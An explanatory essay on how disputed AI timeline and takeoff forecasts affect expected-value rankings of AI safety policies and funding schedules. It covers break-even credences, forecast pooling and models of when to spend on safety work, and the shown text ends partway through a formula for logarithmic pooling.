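# How reliable are expected-value rankings of AI policies when the forecasts behind them are disputed?

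## How forecasts become a ranking of policies

Expected-value ranking compares policies whose results depend on uncertain events. For each policy, an analyst estimates how well it would turn out in each possible future, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that future, and adds up the products. The sum is the policy's expected value, and the policy with the largest sum ranks first. Policy analysts use the method in many fields, but it is harder to apply to artificial intelligence because the probabilities come from people's judgement about technology that does not yet exist, and well-informed people disagree widely about them.

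A forecast input is an uncertain quantity used in a policy model. The two that matter most here are timelines and takeoff speed. Timelines are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do all the programming at an AI company. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Both affect how well a policy works. A law that takes six years to draft and enforce does little good if the systems it covers arrive in two, and a plan to react to warning signs needs some time between the signs and the danger.

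### The calculation step by step

The analyst begins with a list of policies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe one such choice at the AI developer Google DeepMind. Some safety methods could one day offer strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher but available sooner. The team thinks powerful AI systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so it concentrates on methods that engineers can easily add to current model training. The team gives no probability for that date. To turn this into an expected-value ranking, suppose a funder must choose between a quick programme of the rough methods and a slow programme of the theoretical ones.

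Applying decision theory requires putting the problem in a set form. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes this form as a table. Each row is an available act, each column is a state (one way the uncertain contingencies could turn out), and each cell gives the consequence of that act in that state. The formal models also assume, among other things, that the choice of act does not influence which state occurs. AI policies can easily violate this assumption. A law that slows AI development changes when advanced AI arrives, so the arrival date cannot serve as the state. The analyst can instead use the date AI would arrive without the law and have the model calculate the delay.

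Next the analyst needs a distribution for each input. Forecasters usually supply percentiles: the years by which they see a 10 percent, 50 percent (the median) and 90 percent chance of the event. The analyst fits a curve through these points. The forecaster's judgement constrains the curve fairly well between the points, but beyond the last one the shape depends mostly on the family of curves the analyst picked. If forecasters disagree, somebody must also pool their distributions or choose among them.

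A computer then draws values from the curve at random, often many thousands of times. If there is more than one input, each draw contains a value for every input, such as an arrival date and a takeoff speed. This requires a joint distribution, which gives probabilities for combinations of inputs. The analyst runs the model for every policy on every draw, then averages each policy's results. If V(a, x) is the value of policy a when the inputs take the values x, and x₁ to x_N are the N draws, then the expected value of a is approximately [V(a, x₁) + V(a, x₂) + … + V(a, x_N)] / N.

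The analyst should test every policy on the same randomly drawn futures. If each policy had its own set, one might come out ahead only because its futures were more favorable. With a shared set, the analyst can subtract one policy's result from the other's in each future, which cancels much of the random variation. The average of these differences is the expected-value gap, and its sign shows which policy ranks higher.

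The table below applies this to the funder, using invented numbers and only five draws. The quick programme yields 10 units of benefit regardless of when AI arrives. The slow one yields 18 if AI arrives in year 8 or later and nothing if it arrives sooner.

| Draw | Years until advanced AI | Quick programme | Slow programme | Slow minus quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
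| 3 | 9 | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Mean | 12.2 | 10 | 10.8 | +0.8 |

The slow programme ranks first, by 0.8. Two funders could accept every payoff in the table and still rank the programmes differently, because they disagree about the probabilities in the second column. A contested distribution is one on which informed people disagree and which the available evidence does not settle. Deep uncertainty is broader. On Helgeson's account, it covers situations in which decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the available actions, their outcomes, or the value of those outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, the 18 would also be in dispute.

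### The dates that forecasters give

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its timelines every few months. Its usual milestone is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

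A simple model that the group published in August shows where such a date comes from. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. In the model, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date near the end of May 2028.

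Small changes to these figures can move the date by eighteen months, even among forecasters who use the same definition and formula. Surveys of staff at the AI developer Anthropic, after the group corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the automated coder forward to November 2027. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 and keeping the five-month doubling time gives a date of May 2029.

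The group's full model can also estimate the date from company revenue or from the length of the tasks that AI completes, and all three methods gave similar answers. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. His co-author Brendan Halstead got a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035 from the model, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. His figures don't specify how the remaining 20 percent is spread over later dates, such as 2036 or 2090, and the possibility that it never happens. The value of a policy that helps only in the long run may depend on how the analyst distributes that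 20 percent.

Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. A company that didn't need human researchers presumably wouldn't need human programmers either, so the new forecast implies an automated coder by the same date or earlier.

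The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August ones assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August the assumption was unclear, because the group's supplementary material implied an allowance for non-technical delays while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Anyone who treats the April median as a prediction that accounts for politics may be reading it in a way its author did not intend.

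Forecasters outside this group mostly give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects the main forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey, and the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. On Metaculus, a platform that aggregates its users' predictions, the median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI at human level across most kinds of work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts expected AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". That forecast concerns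 AI's effect on society and gives no date for a capability.

| Forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest technically feasible pace | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
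| Metaculus, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the platform's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Expert panel, 2025, in Sarma and colleagues | Effect on society like a "technology of the century" | By 2040, for the median expert |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |

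### How much of the spread is definition

The dates in the table's first and last rows are almost ninety years apart, but the forecasts cover different events. Metaculus must write criteria that someone can check when the time comes, so its target is narrower. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. Forecasters also have different stages in mind. A computer scientist may be predicting when the first system with a given ability will exist inside the company that built it, while an economist may be predicting when such systems will change the labour market. "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, though software spreads much faster than electric motors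 did.

The 69-year gap between the two answers in the AI Impacts survey is harder to explain. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labor may take longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, or that respondents may answer differently when the question is framed differently. If the first explanation is right, the two answers are dates for different events, and a model of job losses should use the later one. If the gap is a framing effect, it reflects how unsettled the respondents' opinions were, and choosing the right event will not remove the problem. As the RAND review summarizes it, high-level machine intelligence means machines that outperform humans at every task. It is hard to name an occupation that such machines would leave unaffected, so framing probably explains a large share of the gap.

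The framing of a question also affects forecasts when the definition stays fixed. Sarma and colleagues report that it can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. A questioner can ask for the year by which the chance of an event reaches 50 percent, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Forecasters' answers to the two questions imply different probability curves, although consistent answers would imply the same one. A modeller who receives only the final curve cannot tell which question produced it.

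Definitions can also change when forecasts are repeated. A later chapter of the same review describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than outperforming people at every task. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. (Language models did most of the drafting, according to the review.) An analyst who paired 2047 with the lower bar would enter the wrong event's date into a model. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

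Forecasters still disagree a good deal once the definitions are settled. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of reaching the AI Futures Project's own milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". That may be numerically close to "likely". Individual forecasters' own estimates have changed by more than this. Eli Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report. A LessWrong commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked their numbers, withdrew the comparison and said their views were not very stable on reflection.

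The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a cleaner case because everyone answered the same question about the same event. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30 percent. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. If the proof stands, and if a result with a human co-author counts, the more sceptical quarter misjudged this question by a wide margin. That would still be only one result, about mathematics, and there is no such record for arrival forecasts as a class. Discussion doesn't reliably close the gaps either. In a tournament on existential risk, skilled generalist forecasters and domain experts still disagreed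 substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. Sarma and colleagues also observe such disagreement among people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

### Takeoff speed

Forecasts of takeoff speed also define their terms differently. Tom Davidson's influential model, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, covers the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. The AI Futures Project measures from the automated coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so a "two-year takeoff" means something different in each. "Fast" can also mean either a sudden jump in capabilities or rapid progress per calendar year. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually, but they set no limit on progress per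 calendar year, because automated research could make the inputs themselves rise very quickly. Two forecasters can agree that AI will advance without jumps but disagree about whether the advance will take months or decades.

The evidence closest to a direct measurement is METR's report of November 2026 on Anthropic. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR spent eleven weeks on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that a composite of test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also offered what it called a guess, that AI itself accounted for around 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derive from this that AI has raised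 the pace to 1.7 times the historical one, which is roughly 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's wider range gives results from 1.08, which is hardly any acceleration, to about 2.5.

Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning behind these numbers. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The forecasters had not expected the result. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave a probability of under 4 percent to an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more by November.

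Naam takes the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research task that AI completes with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam argues that this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while actual research is messy. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because, he says, the company has not released comparable detail. The two camps are using different measures at different companies, so they could both be right. Test scores may be accelerating while AI's performance on messy work lags behind. A takeoff forecast depends on which of the two governs the speed of AI research, and neither set of data is enough to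 determine that.

A modeller must still enter a distribution, and will partly use judgement to adjust the model's output. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which Halstead believes would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. In his August forecast, he therefore randomly assigned each simulated takeoff a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap. He also gave each run a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, to account for delays that the equations miss. These corrections are sensible, but another careful forecaster would have picked different numbers, and the longest and shortest takeoffs in the simulation depend heavily on the numbers chosen.

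### Errors that change the ranking and errors that do not

Some errors in a distribution don't affect the ranking. Suppose the fifth draw in the funder's table, which carries a fifth of the probability, should have been 100 years instead of 30. Correcting it raises the average arrival time from 12.2 years to 26.2 but changes no payoff, because the slow programme finishes well before AI arrives whether that takes 30 years or 100. The slow programme still leads by 0.8.

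If the fifth draw returns to its original value and the third changes from nine years to seven, the slow programme is no longer ready in time in the third draw. Its average falls from 10.8 to 7.2, and the quick programme leads by 2.8. The sharp cut-off at year 8 exaggerates this effect, which would be smaller if the benefit built up gradually. Still, a two-year error reverses the ranking here, although the seventy-year error did not, and a change of wording can shift a forecast by far more than two years, by ten to fifteen.

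## When a different timeline distribution reverses the ranking

A formula for the expected-value gap explains why the seventy-year error left the funder's ranking alone and the two-year error reversed it. Take two policies, A and B, and let t be the date when advanced AI arrives. D(t) is A's payoff minus B's payoff if AI arrives at t, and p(t) is the forecaster's probability density over dates. Subtracting B's expected value from A's gives

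gap = ∫ V(A, t) p(t) dt − ∫ V(B, t) p(t) dt = ∫ D(t) p(t) dt.

If the forecaster thinks AI may never arrive, the analyst also adds the probability of "never" times the difference in payoff in that case.

For the funder, let A be the slow programme and B the quick one. D is −10 if AI arrives before year 8 and +8 from then on. Moving a draw from year 30 to year 100 leaves D at +8, but moving one from year 9 to year 7 changes it to −10. If P is the probability that AI arrives before year 8, the expected value of D is 8(1 − P) − 10P, or 8 − 18P, so the slow programme ranks first as long as P is below 8/18, about 44 percent. P was 40 percent in the original table and 60 percent after the two-year change. Two funders with quite different forecasts running into the next century will agree on the ranking as long as their values of P are on the same side of 44 percent.

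Payoffs that both policies share drop out of the formula. If a forecaster expects early AI to end in disaster and lowers both policies' scores at early dates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. But shared payoffs do affect the gap when it is expressed as a percentage. A lead of 0.8 is 8 percent of a baseline of 10, but less than 1 percent if both policies also get credit for 100 units that would have come anyway.

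If A does at least as well as B at every date, no timeline distribution can put B ahead, so the dispute about dates doesn't affect the choice. If A does better at some dates and worse at others, each policy comes out ahead under a distribution that puts nearly all the probability on the dates that suit it. The existence of such distributions is little reason for worry by itself, since perhaps nobody holds one. How much to worry depends on how close the actual forecasts come to the point where the ranking reverses.

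### When one credence is enough

Suppose the forecaster has only two scenarios, short and medium timelines, and gives short timelines a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of q. Then

gap = q × D(short) + (1 − q) × D(medium).

If A is better in one scenario and B in the other, the gap is zero at exactly one value of q, the break-even credence:

q* = D(medium) / [D(medium) − D(short)].

Each scenario can be a distribution over dates instead of a single date. Averaging D over a blend of two distributions gives the same blend of the two averages, so the formula still holds.

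With many possible arrival dates, the probability that AI arrives before D changes sign is generally not enough to rank the programmes. It was enough for the funder because D was constant on each side of year 8. Suppose instead that the slow programme is 10 units worse if AI arrives in year 2, 1 unit worse if it arrives in year 7, and 4 units better if it arrives after year 8. Two forecasters both give a 50 percent chance of arrival before year 8, but one puts all of that 50 percent on year 2 and the other puts it on year 7. The first gets an expected gap of −3 and the second gets +1.5, so they rank the programmes in opposite orders.

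### What a later forecast does

Some disagreements about timelines can shift the ranking in only one direction. One forecast is later throughout than another if it never gives a higher probability of arrival by any date, a relation statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. If a patient policy's lead over a hasty one, L(t), never falls as the arrival date t gets later, then replacing the earlier forecast with the later one cannot lower the patient policy's expected lead.

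To see why, match the two forecasts percentile by percentile. The date at which the later forecast reaches 10 percent is no earlier than the date at which the other one does, and the same is true at 11 percent, 12 percent and so on. Each matched pair moves probability to a date at which L is at least as large, so the average of L cannot fall. In symbols, if F(t) is the probability that AI has arrived by t and L′(t) is the rate at which the lead grows, the change in the patient policy's lead is

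∫ L′(t) [F_earlier(t) − F_later(t)] dt,

and neither factor is ever negative.

An analyst with five forecasts ordered in this way can run the model on the earliest alone, because if the patient policy wins there, it wins under all five. The shortcut works only if the whole curves are ordered, which a later median does not guarantee. L must also never fall, even at the most distant dates.

### A model of when to spend

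*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) applied this kind of calculation to money. Its model has one funder, who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement (a network of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with their resources) has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and the rest grows. Research means the ability to make AGI go well given full control of the system. Influence means control over how AGI is developed, such as through personal connections or legislation.

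Spending builds up a stock of each, with diminishing returns. The stocks decay, because AI methods change and because the companies that the funder can influence may fall behind. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. One formula combines the two stocks into a level of preparedness, and an S-shaped curve converts preparedness into Q(t), the probability of success if AGI arrives at t. Users decide for themselves what counts as success. It could mean that AGI causes no existential catastrophe, or that it is aligned with human values. The funder looks for the schedule that maximises

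U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt,

where d is a discount rate, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. The payoff V(a, t) in the general formula is therefore Q(t)e^(−dt) under schedule a. A computer searches for the best schedule numerically and doesn't always find it.

The model has around 40 free parameters. Cook estimated them, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse his estimates. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes no more than that. The table gives several of the estimates, with exponents and decay rates converted into more familiar quantities.

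| Input | Cook's guess | His 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Initial yearly growth of unspent money | 20% | 5–40% |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5–5% |
| Extra research growth from doubling research spending | 23% | 7–52% |
| Extra influence growth from doubling influence spending | 15% | 7–41% |
| Time for half of a stock of influence to decay | 2.8 years | 3 months to 4.6 years |

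Cook and Corlouer set the probability of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 at 25 percent in their easy case, 10 percent in the medium one and 4 percent in the hard one. They tell users to set aside the possibilities that AGI will go well or badly whatever anyone does, and to give estimates for a world where the work can matter. Those possibilities change every schedule's score in the same way, so they don't affect which schedule is best.

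Both conditions for the shortcut with later forecasts can fail in this model. The user enters two points on the cumulative curve, and the program fits a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. One input gives AGI a 25 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2030, and another gives it 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060. The second forecast has later dates but is also wider, so the fitted curves cross about two years after 2022. Before then, the second forecast gives the higher probability of AGI, about 0.45 percent against 0.14 percent after one year. A difference this small would rarely matter, but it could change the ranking of a policy with a very large payoff in the first year.

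Discounting is the more serious problem. At 2 percent a year, success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022, so a patient schedule's lead shrinks at remote dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to AI arriving early, in which case the patient schedule trails by 3, and a 60 percent chance to it arriving in mid-century, in which case the schedule leads by 4. Its expected lead is 1.2. If she then decides that the late arrival would come a century later, where discounting has cut the lead to 1, the schedule trails by an expected 0.6. Spending early is now the better choice, even though she expects AI later than before.

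### Two schedules under two forecasts

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) used the model to work out what a funder would gain from better timelines. Its short-timelines distribution has a median of 2027 and half its probability between 2025 and 2030. Its medium-timelines distribution is the Metaculus forecast of the time, with a median of 2039 and half its probability between 2030 and 2060. At medium difficulty, schedule A is best for the short distribution and schedule B is best for the medium one. The payoffs are discounted probabilities of success.

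| | If timelines are short | If timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule B | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| A minus B | +0.035 | −0.045 |

With credence q in short timelines, A's score minus B's is 0.035q − 0.045(1 − q), or 0.08q − 0.045. This is zero at q = 0.045/0.08 = 0.5625, so A ranks first above that credence and B ranks first below it. At a credence of 0.5, A scores 0.170 and B scores 0.175, a difference of only half a percentage point of discounted success. A funder who is certain and wrong loses much more than that. One who is sure of short timelines follows A and loses 0.045 if timelines are medium, while one who is sure of medium timelines follows B and loses 0.035 if they are short.

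Cook's summary gives a 40 percent gain for moving from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and 20 percent for the opposite move. His payoffs imply about 20 percent and 35 percent, respectively, so the summary probably swaps the two directions. The payoffs are safer to use because the break-even credence follows directly from them.

The break-even credence depends on the payoffs, and Cook's second model gives a different one from the same two distributions. In that model the funder has a stock of capacity (people, skills and trust as well as money) and chooses when to use it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The schedule for short timelines scores 0.134 if timelines are short and 0.148 if they are medium. The schedule for medium timelines scores 0.113 and 0.217. The short-timelines schedule is therefore better by 0.021 if timelines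 are short and worse by 0.069 if they are medium, which puts the break-even credence in short timelines at 0.069/0.090, or about 0.77. Someone with a credence of 0.65 in short timelines should act early according to the money model and wait according to the capacity model. An apparent disagreement about timelines may therefore be a disagreement about what the funder has to save.

The more likely scenario doesn't always determine the ranking either. Cook and Corlouer advise most people who expect AGI soon against saving for the case where it comes late, but they found that saving can still be better with a median of 2030 if the present chance of success is tiny (0.1 percent in their example), the discount rate is low, and research can largely substitute for influence. Nothing the funder does then makes much difference if AGI arrives early, so D(short) is close to zero and the unlikely later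 dates determine the ranking. Conversely, they found that a funder with a median of 2050 should spend heavily at once if influence will soon become too expensive and research cannot replace it.

### The chance of a reversal and its cost

The share of forecasters on the other side of a break-even credence can be a misleading estimate of how likely the ranking is to reverse. For example, two panels of ten forecasters might all accept the payoffs in Cook's table. In the first panel, five forecasters give short timelines a credence of 0.52 and five give 0.60. In the second, nine give 0.50 and one gives 0.95.

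| Panel | Schedule chosen | Share who would choose the other | Loss by their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.52, five at 0.60 | B | 50% | 0.003 |
| Nine at 0.50, one at 0.95 | B | 10% | 0.031 |

The first panel's ranking seems about as likely to reverse as not, while the second's seems fairly secure. But a mistake in the first panel would lead to very little loss by any forecaster's estimate, and the loss in the second would be about ten times as large. Multiplying the chance of a reversal by the loss gives an average loss of 0.0015 for the first panel and 0.0031 for the second. The analyst should still report the chance and the loss separately, because the chance depends on how much weight each forecaster gets, which may itself be disputed, while the loss under a particular forecaster's distribution doesn't.

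Medical researchers have reached the same view. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) objected that the usual sensitivity measures captured only how likely a decision was to change, not the accompanying change in payoff. They proposed the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the uncertain facts before choosing, because it accounts for both.

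Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, give the example of an earlier comparison of 37 ways of preventing breast cancer, most of them screening schedules. The original researchers drew the uncertain inputs of their model at random many times. For some values that a health system might place on a year of life, the option with the highest average benefit was best in fewer than 20 percent of the draws. Yet its average lead over the runner-up, with health benefits converted into money, was at most €250. Wolff and colleagues recommend a single chart showing each option's chance of being best and its expected loss, which is its average shortfall from the best option in each draw.

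Their work also shows why the chance of being best is a poor measure when there are many options. In a comparison of 108 lung cancer check-up schedules, many results were so similar that no single schedule was likely to be best. The problem is extreme for spending schedules because the funder can vary the rate continuously. The chance that exactly 12 percent a year is the best rate is practically zero, but a funder who spends 12 percent when 13 would have been best has probably lost very little.

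Near the break-even point, the expected loss from choosing the lower-ranked policy is also much smaller than the loss the funder may discover afterwards. At a credence of 0.55, A and B differ by only 0.001 in expected value, so choosing either is reasonable. But if the wrong scenario comes true, the chosen policy will turn out worse than the other by 0.035 or 0.045, depending on which she chose. A funder who can say only that her credence lies between 0.4 and 0.7 cannot rank A and B by expected value and would need another rule to choose.

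### A schedule fitted to the mixture

Each of Cook's two schedules is the best one for a funder who is sure of the timeline distribution it assumes. A funder who is unsure can instead find the best schedule for a mixture of the two distributions. Suppose, with invented figures, that schedule C scores 0.200 if timelines are short and 0.160 if they are medium, which is worse than A in the first case and B in the second. At a credence of 0.5 in each, C scores 0.180, against 0.170 for A and 0.175 for B.

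With these figures, C is the best of the three at every credence between about 0.35 and 0.72. At a credence of 0.5625, where A and B swap ranks, C leads both by 0.007, so the reversal is between two schedules the funder should have dropped. Analysts who compare only the favourite policies of two opposed camps will tend to find more reversals than a decision maker who considers every available option would face.

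Whether a compromise beats backing one programme depends on what each programme can achieve with part of the money. If the funder in the original table splits her money evenly and half the money buys half of each programme, she gets 10.4, the average of 10 and 10.8. If returns diminish, so that half the money buys 70 percent of each programme, she gets 14.6 and should split. If half the money buys only 30 percent, because a half-built programme is of little use, she gets 6.2 and should pick one. In Cook and Corlouer's model, returns to yearly spending diminish, which favours spreading it out, but the S-shaped success curve is steep in the middle, which can favour concentrating the money on reaching that part.

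Small changes of opinion matter even less once the funder can fine-tune the schedule. Cook found little or no gain from recalculating the schedule after credence in short timelines had moved by less than ten points, and very little after a move between 40 and 60 percent. He also thought that in the money model a small rise in credence could shift the schedule strongly towards early spending, so the funder's behaviour can change a lot while the expected result barely changes.

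The expected value of any fixed schedule plots as a straight line against credence. The best achievable value at each credence is the upper edge of all these lines, and each schedule's line touches that edge at the credence it was designed for. If the edge curves smoothly, the line stays close to it near that point, so the loss from keeping the old schedule grows roughly with the square of the change in credence. Keeping the old schedule after a five-point change then reduces expected value by about a quarter as much as keeping it after a ten-point change.

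### Recommendations that hold across the forecasts

Cook and Corlouer ran the money model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the best average yearly spending for 2022–2030 as a share of the funder's money. The figures in brackets show the improvement over spending 4 percent a year forever, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
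|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.9%) | 5% (+1.6%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures elsewhere, between 6 and 9 percent, for the two later dates in the hard case. At every level of difficulty, spending is slower when the date is later. A harder problem calls for faster spending with a median of 2030 but slower spending with the later medians, so anyone deciding how much to spend needs a view on both the date and the difficulty.

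For a funder deciding only whether to spend more, the timelines dispute does not reverse the ranking, at least over this range of dates. The movement was spending at most 3 percent a year, and the best rate is higher than that in all nine cells. It stayed above 3 percent when Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth of the unspent money. However, the nine cells share the same guesses about returns and decay, so they are not independent confirmations.

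In November 2022 Cook added a follow-up that partly addresses this. He replaced single guesses with distributions for nearly all the parameters and looked for simple spending schedules that did well across a wide variety of the resulting worlds. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. These rates are far below most of those in the first table, though still above 3 percent. Part of the difference may come from the restriction to simple schedules, which don't allow heavy spending for a few years followed by a gradual slowdown. Cook called the results preliminary because he had used few random samples, and they still depend on one person's distributions.

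The follow-up also included a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI in which funders know that it is coming and can spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer had been surprised to find that adding an alarm raised the best spending rate before it, but Cook wrote in the follow-up that leaving it out would probably have raised the rate. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Phil Trammell, an economist whose work on patient philanthropy the paper cites, pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on whether money was counted in dollars or millions of dollars, which can't be right. Cook accepted that the method was flawed and later said that he had not recomputed the results. He noted that the error does not affect the main results, which assume no spending after an alarm. It could still affect the follow-up's results, which include the alarm.

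Cook and Corlouer consider research by people outside the movement the most serious omission. If others will solve much of the problem by mid-century anyway, the patient schedule loses some of its advantage in the scenario it was designed for. Suppose this halves B's lead under medium timelines, from 0.045 to 0.0225, and leaves A's lead under short timelines at 0.035. The break-even credence in short timelines then falls from 0.56 to 0.39. A funder with even odds, who previously had a slight preference for B, should now prefer A, although her timelines haven't changed.

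The model's dates and sums are now out of date. A quarter of the short distribution's probability lay before the end of 2025. The starting $4 billion was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion, and more than half of that larger sum was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the paper appeared. Moving all the dates forward by four years would not correct the payoffs, because they also depend on the money available and on how far research has progressed. The model's structure is still usable. It calculates the payoffs for each policy under each forecast, the differences between them, and the credence at which those differences balance.

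Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly separates the probability of each timeline scenario from "leverage", the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario comes true. Some people argue that leverage is higher under very short timelines because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is greater. These arguments affect the choice between two strategies only if they change the difference between the strategies' payoffs. If a greater risk of takeover lowers both payoffs equally, the break-even credence doesn't change. If having fewer people preparing doubles A's lead under short timelines, the break-even credence falls to 0.39, just as it does when B's lead under medium timelines halves.

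## Combining disagreeing forecasts into one joint distribution

A funder who gives a credence of 0.5 to each of Cook's two timeline distributions in effect averages them. An analyst who asks ten experts for their timelines must also combine the answers before a model can produce a single expected value for each policy. Statisticians call this pooling, and the several ways of doing it can produce different policy rankings from the same forecasts.

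### Three ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. If forecaster i has the density pᵢ(t) and the weight wᵢ, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the pool is

p(t) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(t).

Its mean μ is the weighted average of the forecasters' means μᵢ. Its variance is

σ² = Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²,

so disagreement about the mean makes the pool wider than the forecasts are on average. The expected-value gap, like the mean, is the weighted average of the forecasters' own.

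The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead of adding them:

p(t) = c × p₁(t)^w₁ × p₂(t)^w₂ × …,

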